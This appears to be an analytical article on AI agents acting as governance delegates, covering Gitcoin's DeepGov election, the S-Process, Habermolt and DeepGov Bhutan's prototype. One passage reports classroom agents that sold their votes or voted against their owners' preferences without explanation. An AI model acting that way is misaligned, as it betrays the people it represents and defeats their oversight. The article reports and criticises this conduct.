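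All three reviewed every open-source project in the round and proposed how to divide the money. Under the work plan, each review included a score, a summary, strengths and weaknesses, requested changes and the sources the agent found. The team published the reviews on a website so people could compare how the characters judged the same project. This is one of the better features of the experiment, because a voter who liked Luna's manifesto could read Luna's review of a project the voter knew well and change her mind.

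### Which came first, the groups or the characters?

In its election announcement, *DeepGov Phase 3*, the team wrote that it had derived the constitutions from real community input. The order of events makes this doubtful, at least for the characters. An early draft of *GG23 DeepGov*, with screenshots from mid-March 2025, promised to "include a Gitcoin Communist" before anyone had surveyed the community. The version on Gitcoin's forum named Grant, Luna and Panda in the same post that invited people to take the survey. The work plan describes three personas (Grant was then called Woki) meant to represent three communities within Gitcoin, labelled "Regens", "Technocratic/Liberals" and "Pluralists/Left". The team reported three opinion groups and mapped them onto the characters only afterwards.

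People who know a community well may be able to name its factions in advance, so the team's guess could have been right. But finding three groups only weakly confirms it, because Polis always divides participants into two to five groups. The team also wrote the opening questions, and may have chosen ones that would separate the factions it had in mind.

Panda is the clearest problem, because environmental balance is the first of its values, yet none of the six statements that the team reported as agreed or disputed mentions the environment. Other statements in the survey may have covered it, but the published results support Luna's interest in measurable outcomes and Grant's interest in collective benefit much more than they support anything distinctive about Panda.

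A later proposal to build on the experiment, *DeepGov DebateArena*, refers to the original's "predefined personas" and suggests letting anyone create a politician. A reader of the election announcement asked where the "DAO-ist" or decentralist candidate was. The team's compass, a quiz with three possible results, couldn't help such a voter because it matched everyone with a candidate, including people whom none of the candidates represented.

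The survey probably influenced the wording of the constitutions. The team promised to keep refining them as answers came in, and Grant's platform came to include contributions to the ecosystem, one of the points on which participants agreed. So the team seems to have invented three characters and used the survey to adjust them. It could easily have tested whether the characters matched the groups by giving each group's answers to someone who had never heard of the characters and asking them to describe what the group wanted.

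### The election

Voters chose which character should manage the $25,000. They needed a score above 15 on Gitcoin Passport, a service that estimates whether an address belongs to a unique person. The team extended the deadline from 25 April to 4 May.

The election used quadratic voting, in which *v* votes for a candidate cost *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. This lets people who care strongly cast more votes, but makes it expensive to dominate. Everyone started with 100 credits and received a bonus of five times their past Gitcoin donations. The announcement gives no unit, but if donations count in dollars, someone who has given *d* dollars can cast at most

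$$v = \sqrt{100 + 5d}$$

votes for one candidate. Rounded down to whole votes, this gives:

| Past donations | Credits | Most votes for one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 10 |
| $10 | 150 | 12 |
| $100 | 600 | 24 |
| $1,000 | 5,100 | 71 |
| $10,000 | 50,100 | 223 |

A person who has given $1,000 has 51 times as many credits as a non-donor but only about seven times as many votes, so eight non-donors can outvote her. For most people the bonus would have been small. The average donor in GG23 gave about $9.50, which would have added two votes if it was her only donation. The square root also rewards using several addresses, since someone with eight addresses and no donations would have 80 votes. The election therefore depended on Passport to keep out duplicate accounts.

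Quadratic voting is most useful when people face several questions and have to save credits for the ones that matter most to them. DeepGov's voters had one question and, as far as the published rules show, nothing else to spend their credits on. Someone who slightly preferred Luna had as much reason to spend all 100 credits on her as a passionate supporter did. Voters could also split their credits, for instance by casting eight votes for Luna and six for Grant. The system would have worked much like an ordinary election in which past donors had extra votes.

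The early draft of the plan called these extra votes a "bribe" that funds public goods. The election was meant to run while donations were open, so that people would give more to get more votes. But GG23's donation period ended on 16 April, 18 days before the final deadline. Because the published rule counted past donations, by the end the bonus mostly rewarded people for money they had already given.

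It is also unclear how much of the pool the winner was supposed to control. The announcement described a vote to choose one politician to manage the pool, but the work plan referred to distributing money "according to voting result", which could mean dividing it in proportion to the votes. Suppose Luna had won 40% of the votes, Grant 35% and Panda 25%. If the winner managed the whole pool, Luna would have allocated all $25,000 according to its values, even though 60% of the votes went to the other two. Under a proportional rule, Luna would have allocated $10,000, Grant $8,750 and Panda $6,250. The final allocation would then have reflected the community's disagreement, which was the main advantage of building three agents.

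The team does not appear to have published the election's turnout, winner or payout, and the election thread contains none of them. *DeepGov DebateArena* cites more than 820 messages exchanged within one week as proof of high engagement, but a few enthusiasts could have written most of them, and the count doesn't show how many people voted. So there is no basis for calling the election a success or a failure, and no evidence that it decided where the $25,000 went.

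### The $6,000 that the agents did allocate

The allocation of a smaller sum, $6,000, is better documented. Regen Coordination, a network that funds ecological and social projects, ran its own round within GG23 with $96,000 for 50 projects. In *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*, Bryant, Aiyeloja and the Regen Coordination Council (2025) reported that they had distributed $90,000 and set aside $6,000 to allocate with DeepGov. A later reply in the same thread announced that the AI politicians had allocated the $6,000. Bryant and Aiyeloja's version on Gitcoin's website, *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination*, also lists it as allocated through the partnership. This seems to be the only real money that the AI politicians divided, and it was separate from the $25,000.

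AI had only an advisory role in allocating the other $90,000. The language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each rated every project from 1 to 10 on five criteria. At least three people then reviewed each project, and the average of their scores became its final rating. These ratings determined how half of the matching money was distributed, and the rest was distributed using Gitcoin's usual quadratic funding formula, which rewards projects for having many separate donors. The criteria came from the network's mission and goals, not from a distilled survey.

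The organisers were pleased with the models' reports but found the work slow, because they had to run each project through both models by hand and copy the scores into a spreadsheet. The money was also spread quite evenly. No project received as much as $4,000, and most of those at the bottom still got over $1,000. The organisers acknowledged that this may have given the best projects too little.

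In a feedback survey across the network's rounds, one respondent complained that the evaluation favoured people who could describe their work in technical, metrics-heavy language over those doing useful work on the ground. The same problem could affect Grant, Luna and Panda, since they too judged projects largely by their applications. A better constitution wouldn't fix this, because an agent can apply a community's values perfectly and still fund the wrong project if the application is misleading.

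### Shared agents with votes of their own

DeepGov's politicians divided money but didn't vote in a DAO. Other projects have built agents that vote in blockchain governance, including Olas's Governatooorr, Polkadot's Cybergov and the DeGov Agent. The DeGov Agent is a clear example of a shared delegate. It runs on DeGov, a platform that DAOs use to hold their votes. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025) explains that members assign their voting power to the agent by approving a transaction. The agent then analyses each proposal and votes autonomously before the deadline, and DeGov tells members that they no longer need to monitor proposals.

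Each DAO has only one such agent, so members who dislike its judgement can delegate to a person but can't choose a different AI. The agent also always appears first in the list of delegates. Messias and Ide partly blamed this kind of placement for the concentration of votes among human delegates, and there's little reason to expect members to treat an AI at the top of the list differently.

The guide mentions an "agreed voting strategy" without explaining who agrees on it. A proposal to upgrade the agent describes one possible strategy, which would base 30% of the decision on votes on the blockchain, 30% on the forum discussion, 25% on a Twitter poll and 15% on Twitter comments. The agent would need no constitution or training on past decisions, because it would collect opinions on each proposal.

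But those opinions needn't come from the members who delegated to it. Suppose Dana and several thousand others delegate 20 million tokens to the agent because they worry about administrative costs. If early voters, forum regulars and people on Twitter all like the 2-million-token grant, the agent will vote For and add the 20 million tokens to a majority that Dana's group wanted to oppose. Members could check the public record afterwards to see how often this happens. DeGov's guide doesn't include a voting record, so a member has little evidence to help her decide whether to delegate.

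## Building one agent for each member

If Dana had her own agent, she wouldn't have to worry that early voters or people on Twitter would decide her vote. But the agent would rely on information about her, and it would start with very little. She delegated because she didn't have time to explain her views.

### What the agent knows about its principal

The quickest method is for Dana to write down her values. *AI digital twins at the governance table* (2026), the home page of Simocracy, a platform for personal delegates, says she can create one in five minutes. But a statement that short determines her vote on very few proposals, and a language model will fill the gaps with whatever it learned in training.

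Dana's past votes are public, so the agent can read them without bothering her. But the members who most need a delegate rarely vote, so they have the shortest voting records. Dana's messages and forum posts would give the agent more text, including some of her reasons. Most of them are about other things, though, and she wrote a few just to avoid an argument.

An interview can fill some of these gaps. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an agent that takes part in debates. The agent interviews its user and saves what seems worth keeping in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges it knows enough to represent her, and writes an opinion. She can also send it to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

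These topic interviews seem to make agents' opinions more distinctive. The researchers scored how similar opinions were within each debate, with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, against 0.649 after a topic interview. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all the agents in that debate had what the researchers call a substantial memory, but that can mean as little as 200 characters, or about two sentences. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The model probably produced its default opinion when it had too little information about the user. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

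An agent's choice of interview questions can also distort a member's answers. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

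All of this makes correction important. Habermolt users can edit anything their agent has produced, including its memory, and a weekly email shows them the action that most risks misrepresenting them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Correcting the memory changes only future opinions, so users have to find and fix the old ones themselves, and a more active agent leaves more of them to check. Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether the agent misunderstood them or they changed their minds. Dana has a reason to check earlier votes only if there was a misunderstanding.

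### When to vote and when to ask

An agent that can tell when it is guessing could check with Dana before it votes, instead of relying on her to find mistakes later. The rule "vote if confident, otherwise ask" might work like this:

1. Check the mandate. If Dana has reserved this kind of proposal for herself, ask her.
2. Estimate how likely she would be to choose For, Against or Abstain if she studied the proposal. Call the highest of these probabilities *c*.
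3. If *c* is at least the threshold *t*, cast that vote.
4. Otherwise, send her a summary, the reason for the doubt and a deadline.
5. If she answers, cast her vote and save the answer. If she doesn't, follow the instruction she gave in advance, which could be to abstain or to cast the best guess.

The right threshold depends on how much Dana minds a wrong vote. Suppose a question takes her *m* minutes to answer, and she would give up *w* minutes to prevent one wrong vote. Voting without asking then costs her (1 − *c*)*w* minutes on average, and asking costs *m*, so the agent should ask whenever *c* is below

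$$t = 1 - \frac{m}{w}$$

If answering a question takes a member 10 minutes and she considers a wrong vote as bad as losing 50 minutes, the threshold is 0.8. For a proposal that matters four times as much to her, it rises to 0.95.

Suppose her DAO holds 100 votes a year. The agent is 95% sure of her choice on 40 of them, 85% sure on 20, 70% sure on 20 and 55% sure on the last 20. If it never asked her, it would cast about 20 wrong votes (2 + 3 + 6 + 9).

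| Threshold | Questions to Dana | Her time per year | Wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 3 h 20 min | 11 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 6 h 40 min | 5 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 h | 2 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 takes her about 33 minutes for each wrong vote prevented, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 67, which is more than she is willing to spend.

The table assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. If the agent is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a threshold of 0.8 leaves 11 wrong votes instead of 5, and Dana gets no warning. One simple check is to give the model each proposal twice, with the options in opposite orders. If the answer changes, the agent should ask its member, whatever confidence it reports. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found that in some cases models gave the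 same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

The table's figures also depend on Dana replying. If she ignores half of the 40 questions and the agent votes on its best guess, the number of wrong votes rises from 5 to 12 or 13. Few Habermolt users corrected anything, so expecting prompt answers to 40 questions a year would be optimistic. She would be safer telling the agent to abstain when she doesn't reply.

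### From augmented democracy to personal stewards

The idea of a personal delegate predates today's language models. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen would train a software agent to act for her on individual policies. Parties offer policies in bundles, partly because few voters have time to judge them one by one. An agent could judge each policy for a citizen, so she could support one party's tax policy and another's energy policy.

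Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presential election. As Gudiño-Rosero recounts in his thesis, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained language models on data from half of the volunteers and used the models to predict the other half's choices. The best model was right about 77% of the time, but it had only each person's demographic traits, such as age, education and political leaning, so it was predicting what someone like Dana would want. Estimates of the whole group's preferences improved more when a model also had some of each person's own choices.

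Gudiño-Rosero also reports that a trained model reproduced the group's preferences better than one given only extra text in its prompt, and he takes this as support for building personal agents by training. However, the extra text summarised the programme of each volunteer's preferred candidate and contained nothing the volunteer had written, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well a constitution in Dana's own words would work.

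Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further and would give every citizen an agent that votes on all legislation. The owner decides how much freedom it has and when to step in. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer who applies expertise to a client's interests, rather than a clone of the owner's politics. Suppose Dana would support the 2-million-token grant only because she overlooked the applicants' conflict of interest. A faithful clone would vote For, while a good lawyer would vote Against. The rule in the previous section is closer to the lawyer approach, because the agent has to vote as Dana would if she had studied the proposal. That gives it more room to replace her judgement with its own.

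Lavi's main worry is that only people who already hold power could set up such a system, and they would lose by doing so. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the system has a small chance of adoption if someone develops it and none if nobody does. DAOs avoid part of this problem because members can already delegate to any address, including an agent's, without permission from whoever is in charge.

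NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, from October 2025, set dates for such agents. Its plan was more modest than the "AI President" to govern NEAR that Rettig (2025) had announced a few months earlier in *H-AI-L to the Chief*. The first step, due by the end of 2025, was a dashboard to screen forum proposals for clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's mission. An AI delegate that votes based on those evaluations would follow in early 2026, and an agent that adds and removes members of working groups by mid-2026.

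NEAR's first delegate would therefore have been shared, with NEAR's priorities rather than each member's. The plan includes personal versions only as a possible upgrade, in which members copy the delegate and add their own private memory. Another listed upgrade would let members track how well the delegate represents them, though they would want that before delegating anything.

The foundation released an early version of the dashboard. One forum member praised it but said it was too early to give an agent much voting power, and suggested a cap. The delegate doesn't seem to have launched. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* schedules work on "delegate experience" for the first half of 2026 but lists no AI delegate for those months. The roadmap is weak evidence because the AI products had a separate plan, but a launch would probably have left some public trace.

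Buterin set out his own version in a post on X on 21 February 2026. Rodrigues (2026) reported for CoinDesk that each member would have a model trained on their values, which would vote on the thousands of decisions DAOs face and bring only critical issues to the member. Whether the agent asks the member therefore depends on the proposal's importance as well as the agent's doubt, as in the formula above, where a trivial proposal has a small *w* and the agent rarely asks. Prediction markets would reward good proposals and filter out spam before any agent had to read it. No DAO appears to have used stewards of this design since.

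### What Buterin's privacy tools would protect

A steward that knows Dana well holds a lot of private information, and every vote it casts reveals some of that information. Lavi thinks people now care much less about political privacy than they used to, but Buterin's design assumes they still care. According to TodayOnChain's summary of the design, zero-knowledge proofs would hide who voted and how, while secure hardware or multi-party computation would protect sensitive data during processing.

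A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Dana's agent could prove that someone on the list of eligible voters authorised this vote and hasn't voted before, without revealing which address she uses. This works less well when tokens determine the weight of a vote. If the software publishes a vote of 5,137 tokens and only one address holds that number, anyone can work out which address cast it.

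Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Dana's agent could run there on somebody else's server and read her messages without exposing them to the operator. The chip can also certify which program ran, though not whether the program is any good. Dana would still have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips.

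Multi-party computation splits data among several computers so that none of them can read it. Suppose Dana privately gives a job applicant a 7 and Eli, another invented member, gives a 3. Dana's software splits her 7 into 12, −9 and 4 and sends one number to each of three servers. Eli's splits his 3 into −5, 6 and 2. Each server adds the two numbers it receives, and the results are 7, −3 and 6, which sum to the correct total of 10. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which each piece looks random.) No server can learn either score unless all three combine their numbers. The total can still reveal a score, since Dana can subtract her 7 from 10 to get Eli's 3. Running a large language model this way is very slow, so an agent that reads long proposals would more likely use secure hardware.

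Rodrigues reports that the design is also meant to prevent coercion and bribery. Anonymity alone can't do that, because Dana could let a buyer watch while she writes her agent's instructions. None of these tools would help either if the agent had misunderstood her. She would need a private record of its votes to find out, but a buyer could demand to see that record if she could show it to others as proof.

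BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin that low turnout, concentrated power and social pressure are problems, but proposes that people cast cryptographically protected votes themselves. This removes the risk that an AI will misinterpret a member's views, but members would still have to read the proposals, and most delegate to avoid that reading.

### Simocracy's public digital twins

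Simocracy comes closest to a working system of personal delegates, and its approach to privacy is nearly the opposite. Bhutan AI Residency's *What came next* (2026) presents it as the successor to DeepGov Bhutan and adapts Buterin's slogan to "Sims as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". A sim is a personal agent with a cartoon avatar, a constitution that lists its owner's values, priorities and red lines, and a separate speaking style. One sample style calls for long German sentences and no emoji. Such details may make the sim feel more like its owner without bringing its judgement any closer to hers.

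GainForest's *pi-simocracy*, an extension for using sims from a terminal, adds a sim's constitution and style to a general language model's prompt, much as DeepGov did with its politicians. Owners correct their sims by editing that text, and Simocracy promises that the AI will rewrite a constitution only when its owner asks.

Her sim then joins a gathering, such as a grant round or a DAO vote, where it reads the proposals, debates them with other sims and reports back. The sim recommends a decision and she confirms it, but by the time she sees its advice, the sim has already argued in public under her name.

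Constitutions, comments and funding decisions become public records on the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. Each record has a digital signature, so anyone can check which account it came from and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show that the account's owner read the record, or that she has only one account. Applicants can also read a member's constitution to see what would appeal to her sim. Simocracy is still small, with 146 sims, 11 gatherings and 29 proposals on its home page.

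### Spending a budget in small steps

To divide money, Simocracy uses the S-Process, which it takes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on AI safety. *S* stands for simulation. As *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains, human recommenders specify how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, then adjust their figures after discussion. The simplest version needs two numbers for each applicant: the value *v* of the first dollar, and the amount *M* beyond which more money would be useless. If the value falls in a straight line, the next dollar after *x* dollars is worth

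$$v\left(1 - \frac{x}{M}\right)$$

In Simocracy, each sim supplies these curves, and an optimiser repeatedly gives a small sum to the proposal where the next dollar is most valuable. In one round, seven sims divided $5,000 among eight proposals this way.

Suppose Dana's and Eli's sims have $4,000 to divide between a developer tool and a workshop, in steps of $1,000. Dana's sim values the first dollar for the tool at 10 and the first dollar for the workshop at 2, and the value of each additional dollar falls until it reaches zero at $5,000 for the tool and $2,000 for the workshop. Eli's sim starts at 3 for the tool and 6 for the workshop, and both values reach zero at $3,000. If the optimiser averages the two sims' values, it spends the money as follows.

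| Step | Next dollar for the tool (Dana, Eli, average) | Next dollar for the workshop (Dana, Eli, average) | $1,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 3, 6.5 | 2, 6, 4 | Tool |
| 2 | 8, 2, 5 | 2, 6, 4 | Tool |
| 3 | 6, 1, 3.5 | 2, 6, 4 | Workshop |
| 4 | 6, 1, 3.5 | 1, 4, 2.5 | Tool |

Averaging the curves gives the tool $3,000 and the workshop $1,000. But there are other ways to combine them, and Simocracy's makers don't explain which they use. In the original process, each recommender controls a share of the money. If each sim had $2,000 and they took turns, Dana's would give all its money to the tool and Eli's would give all its money to the workshop, so each project would get $2,000.

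Averaging also gives more weight to sims that use larger numbers. If Eli's sim doubled all its values, the averaging optimiser would also split the money evenly, even though his priorities hadn't changed. When the sims take turns, doubling has no effect, because each sim compares only its own values.

The difference grows with the number of sims. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process that favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. If seven sims averaged their values, a project that one sim rated 6 and the rest rated 0 would score less than 1 and probably get no funding. So a community that adopts the S-Process to protect unusual ideas should check how its software combines the curves.

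### What agents add by debating among themselves

When members debate a grant in person, they can learn facts, change their minds and find a compromise. It's less clear what happens when their agents debate for them. *Habermolt* credits Jarrett and colleagues (2025) with the demanding standard that an agent should bring about the same group outcome as its principal would have by taking part herself. But people often change their minds when they take part, so an agent could fail this test either by sticking to its principal's current opinion or by changing it on her behalf.

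Agents can also act against their principals' wishes. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a simulated legislature in a Stanford class of thirty. One student's agent sold its vote on every proposal, and another voted against its human's preferences on every issue and wouldn't explain why. These classroom anecdotes don't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that debates between agents can turn into bargaining that nobody asked for.

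Habermolt gives a better idea of what the debates produce. Its agents read one another's opinions, propose statements that the whole group might accept, and rank the proposals. A voting rule then picks the winner. When somebody adds a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to move it. Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each debate, so the agents don't seem to have returned. There is also little sign that any agent changed its position after hearing from the others.

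The researchers compared the winning statements from ten debates with statements a single language model wrote from the same opinions. Two other models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged which statement better represented each agent's user and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

| Method | Preferred to the basic single call (OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge) | Ease of acting on it, from 1 to 5 (OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge) |
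|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Single call with an instruction to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Basic single call | 50%, 50% by definition | 1.8, 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a group has to choose between a statement its members recognise as their own and one it can act on. The OpenAI judge's scores support this, but the Anthropic judge's scores suggest otherwise. By those scores, a single model call with the right instruction represented users almost as well as weeks of activity among agents, and its statements were much easier to act on. The study had only ten debates and no ratings from the users themselves, so we can't tell which judge was right. The agents' debate may add very little beyond what a good summary would provide.

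Gudiño-Rosero found a clearer benefit in using agents to bring out views that an organisation tends to hide. He built agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers between 2003 and 2023, and had agents from the same party deliberate on twelve measures that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal opinions than its official communications did, mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. Official communications are easy to improve on in this respect, since parties write them partly to look united. Still, a DAO could use agents in the same way to find objections that its largest delegates haven't mentioned.

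Dana spent a week on the forum before she discovered the applicants' conflict of interest. If Eli's agent raised it in a debate, her agent could tell her within minutes. Her agent could also predict her reaction and change her vote, but it would be guessing at an opinion she hasn't formed yet. Under the rule for asking, a discovery like this should usually lower the agent's confidence enough that it asks her. She would then have the most useful fact from the debate and still make up her own mind. But she would miss the arguing itself, which Low and Duys consider much of the point of deliberation, because people sharpen their views and learn civic habits by arguing.

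## DeepGov Bhutan

In June 2025, about seven weeks after Gitcoin's election closed, the DeepGov team built a prototype in Bhutan that checked people's identity with a state-backed wallet and then asked for their views on public policy. Most online surveys can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. Polis recognises a browser, and Gitcoin's election relied on a score that only estimates whether an address belongs to a unique person. A state can check this more reliably because it already keeps a register of its citizens.

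The team wanted the prototype to produce an AI that would judge funding proposals by citizens' values, which is most of what a shared delegate does. However, the prototype had no tokens, cast no votes and didn't serve a DAO.

### Three days in Paro

The wallet is Bhutan's National Digital Identity (NDI), a phone app in which people keep digitally signed facts about themselves. An official body signs a statement, such as a citizen's name or home address, and the citizen stores it on her phone. When a service asks for one of those facts, she approves the request and the wallet sends a proof. The service can check the signature against a published key, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer. *Hackathon explores new ideas for Bhutan's National Digital ID* (2025), from the national broadcaster BBS, presents NDI as a way for people to control their information without relying on big companies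 or central authorities. That fairly describes how services check a credential, but the state still decides who gets one.

By February 2025, 13 government services used NDI, according to GovInsider's *Bhutan’s hackathon throws up 13 innovative solutions around decentralised ID*. GovTech Bhutan, the government's technology agency, wanted to add 15 more. It also invited outside developers to find new uses for NDI at a hackathon in Paro from 25 to 27 June. The Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that funds work on Ethereum, supported the event. About 70 people took part, in ten local and three international teams.

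DeepGov entered as an international team of four: David Dao, Sharfy Adamantine, Carl Barrdahl and Satyam Mishra. They shared first place with Cyberchain, a Bhutanese team whose app connects artisans with buyers and uses NDI to show that the artisans are genuine. BBS's *NDI hackathon sparks innovative apps for public use* (2025) gives the judging criteria as innovation, usability and impact. Bhutan's education ministry, MoESD, lists relevance to the theme, originality, and execution and design. Neither list includes how accurately a survey app reports opinions, which the judges could hardly have tested in three days. The prize is good evidence that the team built an impressive demonstration quickly, but it doesn't show that the app could represent anyone.

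Each winning team received 250,000 ngultrum, or about $2,900, according to Biometric Update's *Bhutan hosts decentralized application hackathon with Ethereum Foundation*. The organisers promised the winners priority support at the TechPark Incubation Centre in Thimphu and planned to work with them to add their apps to public services. A government department set aside another 500,000 ngultrum for the 13 teams to continue their work. It is unclear from the reports whether each team received that sum or all of them shared it, in which case an equal share would have been about $450.

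### One citizen's path through the prototype

Pema, an invented teacher in a rural district, wants to tell the government what she thinks about village schools. DeepGov's *Team 12*, the README file published with its code, describes the system she would use.

She opens Takin, a chatbot on Telegram. It requests proof of her identity, and she approves the request in her NDI wallet. NDI then notifies the chatbot, which checks an attached code to make sure the notification isn't forged.

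Takin asks about schools, and she answers by text or voice message. The software transcribes her voice messages, and an OpenAI model writes Takin's replies by default. The organisers set the subject in the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, so they could switch from schools to healthcare without building a new app.

The software stores Pema's answers in a database under a code that replaces her user ID. It then uses broad listening to group opinions and shows policymakers the results on a dashboard, including areas of agreement, clusters of shared values and signs of polarisation. After 15 interactions, Pema earns a "Civic Champion" credential for her wallet, which she could use to claim rewards. Finally, an AI uses what citizens have said to review proposals for projects and funding.

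The credential depends more on how many messages people send than on how much thought they put into them. DeepGov's README describes 15 interactions as "meaningful participation" but mentions no check on what people write. Pema could send 15 one-word replies in a few minutes, since the system allows 100 requests an hour. If the rewards had any value, some people would chat just to collect them, and the software would group their filler with everyone else's opinions.

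Takin's principles are a more serious problem. The team drew them from Gross National Happiness, the policy under which Bhutan treats culture, the environment and well-being as goals alongside economic growth. The README describes responses that emphasise cultural preservation, sustainability and community well-being "over pure economic metrics". Many Bhutanese probably agree with those priorities, but the chatbot is supposed to find out what they think. Pema, for example, might accept a factory near her village because her former pupils keep leaving to find work, but Takin may ask her about the forest without asking about jobs. An interviewer's choice of questions can turn a supporter of a policy into an opponent. The team could have given Takin neutral instructions and applied Gross National Happiness only when reviewing proposals, where anyone could see its effect.

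### A rating of 92 out of 100

The evidence for the last step is much weaker than for the rest. According to the team's slides for the Bhutan AI Residency, it built the system in 48 hours. The slides and the README document the parts as follows.

| Part | Evidence that it ran |
|---|---|
| NDI login | Connection to NDI's staging environment; slide of a completed login |
| Takin chatbot | Setup instructions; slide of a conversation |
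| Dashboard | Setup instructions; slide with topics such as education and social inclusion |
| Civic Champion credential | Credential format and a rule for issuing it |
| AI review of proposals | Slide of one sample review; no separate setup instructions |

A staging environment is a copy of a system that developers use for testing before release. Connecting to it shows that the software could work with NDI, but not that ordinary citizens logged in with their real wallets. The team doesn't appear to have published how many people took part, and the hackathon reports don't describe any national consultation or binding decision that used the prototype.

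The sample review gives a project 92 out of 100 and marks it approved, with sections for strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. The slide doesn't show what would have lowered the score to 80, or whether any citizen's answer affected it.

DeepGov's README lists, under "Key Features", a "distilled value-aligned AI" that reviews proposals and "represents citizens at scale". But the overview at the top of the file describes this AI as something people could develop in the future with the data. The README describes no training data, training step or finished model, and lists no software for training one. The language models it names are OpenAI's and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and the chatbot uses either one through prompting.

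So the reviewer was probably a general model with written instructions, like Gitcoin's three politicians, which would have been a reasonable choice. But the link between those instructions and the citizens is missing. The instructions could have come from conversations with Takin, from test messages the team wrote, or from the team's own reading of Gross National Happiness. The reviewer could be said to represent people only if the instructions came from those conversations, and then only the people who had talked to Takin.

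The team could easily test this link by replacing the citizens' answers with the opposite answers, rebuilding the instructions and reviewing the same project again. If the answers changed from favoring small village schools to favoring large central ones, a plan for a village school should lose points. A second score of 92 would mean that the model's general standards for good projects had determined the result.

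### What the hashing protects

BBS said the app collects "verified but anonymous" feedback. Mishra told the broadcaster that users' privacy was among the hardest parts of the work, and that the app hides the data people send and takes only what they choose to share. But the method the team describes gives users pseudonyms, and pseudonymous answers are easier to trace than anonymous ones.

The software uses a function called HMAC-SHA256 to turn each user's ID into a code:

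$$\text{code} = \text{HMAC}(\text{key}, \text{ID})$$

The result looks random, and nobody can run the function backwards to get the ID. The README calls the added ingredient a salt, but like a key, it protects people only if it stays secret. Someone who steals the database without the key would see a string of characters in place of Pema's ID.

The same ID always gives the same code, though, so all of Pema's messages stay linked. Anyone who has the key can also run the function on a list of known IDs and look for matches. Bhutan has fewer than a million people, so an ordinary laptop could test everyone's ID in seconds. The operator can therefore find Pema's answers at any time, and an official can get them by ordering the operator to look.

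Two of the app's features depend on this. The software can't award Pema a credential after 15 interactions unless it recognises her each time. The team also promises that she can withdraw at any time, and the software can only delete her answers if they are linked to her. But if a summary or the reviewer's instructions already reflect what she said, her influence remains after her answers are deleted.

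Her answers can also identify her without the code. Suppose the database keeps each person's district, sex and year of birth, and Pema's district has 4,000 people. If their ages are spread over about 80 years, about 25 people share her sex and birth year. If she mentions that she teaches mathematics at the district's only secondary school, most of her neighbours could name her. DeepGov promises in its README to store only necessary identity attributes, but which ones are necessary depends on the analysis. For example, a dashboard that compares districts requires data on where people live.

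By default, Pema's messages also leave the country. Telegram carries them and could read them, because its chats with bots aren't end-to-end encrypted. OpenAI's model receives the text to generate a reply. Hashing her ID doesn't help in either case, because the sensitive part is what she wrote.

To address the second problem, the team recommends that governments run the language model on their own computers for sensitive work. The README shows how to replace OpenAI's model with Llama 3.1 in a few lines of code, which would keep the text of the conversation away from OpenAI. The instructions don't cover Telegram or the transcription of voice messages, so an operator would have to deal with those separately.

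Self-hosting also changes who can read Pema's opinions. With the default setup, an American company has her words but no easy way to tell who she is. If the government hosts everything, it holds her words, the key and the identity register. That may improve national data sovereignty, but it may also make it riskier for a teacher to criticise the education ministry that employs her.

A safer design would separate the identity check from the opinions. Simocracy Bhutan, an account that describes Bhutanese software projects, lists an e-voting prototype called Genesis that stores votes apart from the identity check. For a survey, one organisation could confirm that Pema is an eligible citizen and give her an untraceable single-use pass, and another could collect her answers. She would need a new pass for each topic, so nobody could link her views on schools to her views on the monarchy. But Takin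 couldn't link her interactions across topics either, so she couldn't build up 15 of them toward a credential.

### One citizen, one voice

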